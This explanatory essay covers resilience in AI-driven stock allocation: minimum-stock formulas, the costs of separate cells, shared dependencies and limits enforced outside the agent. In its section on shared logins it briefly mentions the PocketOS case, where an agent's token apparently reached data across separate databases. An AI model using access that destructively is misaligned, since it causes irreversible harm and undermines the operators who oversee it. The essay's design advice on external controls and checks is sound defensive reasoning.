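Companies often buy an allocation agent to remove idle capacity and stock. Lean manufacturing, the school of management that grew out of Toyota's methods, makes a qualified case against holding spare stock. According to Michel Baudin's Blog (2020), a lean factory keeps enough stock for routine trouble such as icy roads and traffic jams, but does not use stock as a hedge against fires, floods or pandemics.

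It is reasonable for stocks to cover only short delays, because no affordable stock of brake parts would last the months a supplier needs to rebuild after burning down. A truck sent to the wrong plant, like an icy road, delays parts for hours, and a company that lets software make thousands of decisions a day should expect that to happen.

The Ford project also gives the objection some support. SCDigest reports that the time to survive at some supplier sites was many months, in some cases almost a year, which gave Ford a chance to reduce stock there. The answer is to protect a minimum and let the agent cut the rest:

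minimum stock = use per hour × (detection delay + repair time)

The minimum for the brake parts is 1,000, so the agent may remove 200 of the 1,200. If it removed 300, the line would stop for an hour after each fault of this kind. A better alarm can reduce the stock needed. If staff noticed a missing truck after one hour instead of four, the minimum would fall to 700.

Spare capacity in cells needs a similar comparison. Ten cells need 137 more spare units than a shared pool. If a unit costs $1,000 a year, separation costs $137,000 a year. If a failure of the whole operation costs $2 million and a failure of one cell costs $200,000, each contained failure saves $1.8 million. The cells then pay for themselves if, more than about once every 13 years, they contain a fault that would have stopped the whole operation. With these invented costs, a company that expects one such fault in 50 years should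 keep the pool.

Whoever is accountable for the cost of a stoppage, such as the head of the assembly plant, should set the minimum stock level, using detection and repair times from drills instead of suppliers' estimates. Neither the agent nor a manager whose bonus depends on low stock should set it, because the savings from low stock appear every month and a stoppage may not come for years. Software outside the agent should enforce the minimum, and the agent can request a lower one but not impose it.

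This is harder when the risk lies in another company. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that Ford spends too little with some of its riskiest suppliers to insist on a second factory. They suggest designing cars around standard parts, so that Ford places larger orders with each supplier and gains bargaining power.

When several companies share a network, what is best for one can be worse for another. Brummitt and colleagues simulated two linked networks of unequal capacity, varying p, the probability that a node in one network links to the other. The smaller network had the fewest large cascades at a p of about 0.05, and the larger one at about 0.3. Neither level minimised the largest cascades across both. A regulator is therefore better placed than any one owner to set the minimum for a grid or another essential network.

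### What the cells still share

Ten cells can have separate trucks and drivers and still fail together if one agent, data source or login serves them all. Let s be the share of faults that begin in something all the cells use. If every other fault stays in one cell, then:

average share of the operation affected = s + (1 − s) / number of cells

If an operation is divided into ten equal cells that share nothing, a fault stops 10% of it on average. If a tenth of faults begin in a part that all the cells share, and so stop the whole operation, the average rises to 19%. Dividing the operation into 100 cells would still leave the average at just under 11%, so removing the shared part does more good than adding cells.

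The AWS outage of October 2025 began because programs in separate zones all updated the same address record. A shared login is just as dangerous. At PocketOS, splitting the data into separate databases under the same account would not have protected it from the agent's token. AWS recommends giving each cell its own account where possible.

Xing and Lin (2025) explain in *Looking Forward* why such links are easy to miss. They divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom, through data and models, to agents at the top. Failures can spread between agents in the top layer, but also up and down between layers. Upward spread is probably more common, since each layer depends on those below it. Making one layer robust is therefore not enough. Ten dispatch agents may look independent on an organisation chart but all read the same stock database, and agents that run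 on the same language model may make the same mistake in every cell.

Xing and Lin recommend mapping these dependencies, monitoring several layers together, and checking a model's output before an agent acts on it. Their chapter is a research agenda without measurements, so it doesn't show how much these measures help. They also propose saving energy and money by reducing backups and checks when the risk is low, which is sensible only if the risk estimate, like any monitor, has its own source of data. Otherwise a false stock report could make the risk look low and remove the checks that would have caught the error.

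Some sharing is unavoidable. Every cell in AWS's design relies on the router, which AWS calls a single point of failure. AWS advises keeping the router as simple as possible and letting it work from the last list of customers and cells it received, so it can continue when the system that writes the list is down. The router could still receive a wrong list, so a company also has to check each new list before the router uses it.

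A map of dependencies will probably miss some, because people draw it from what they believe the system does. A company can test the separation by revoking one cell's login or cutting off its data feed on a quiet day, with staff ready to restore it. If trucks in another cell stop, the two cells share a dependency that the map missed.
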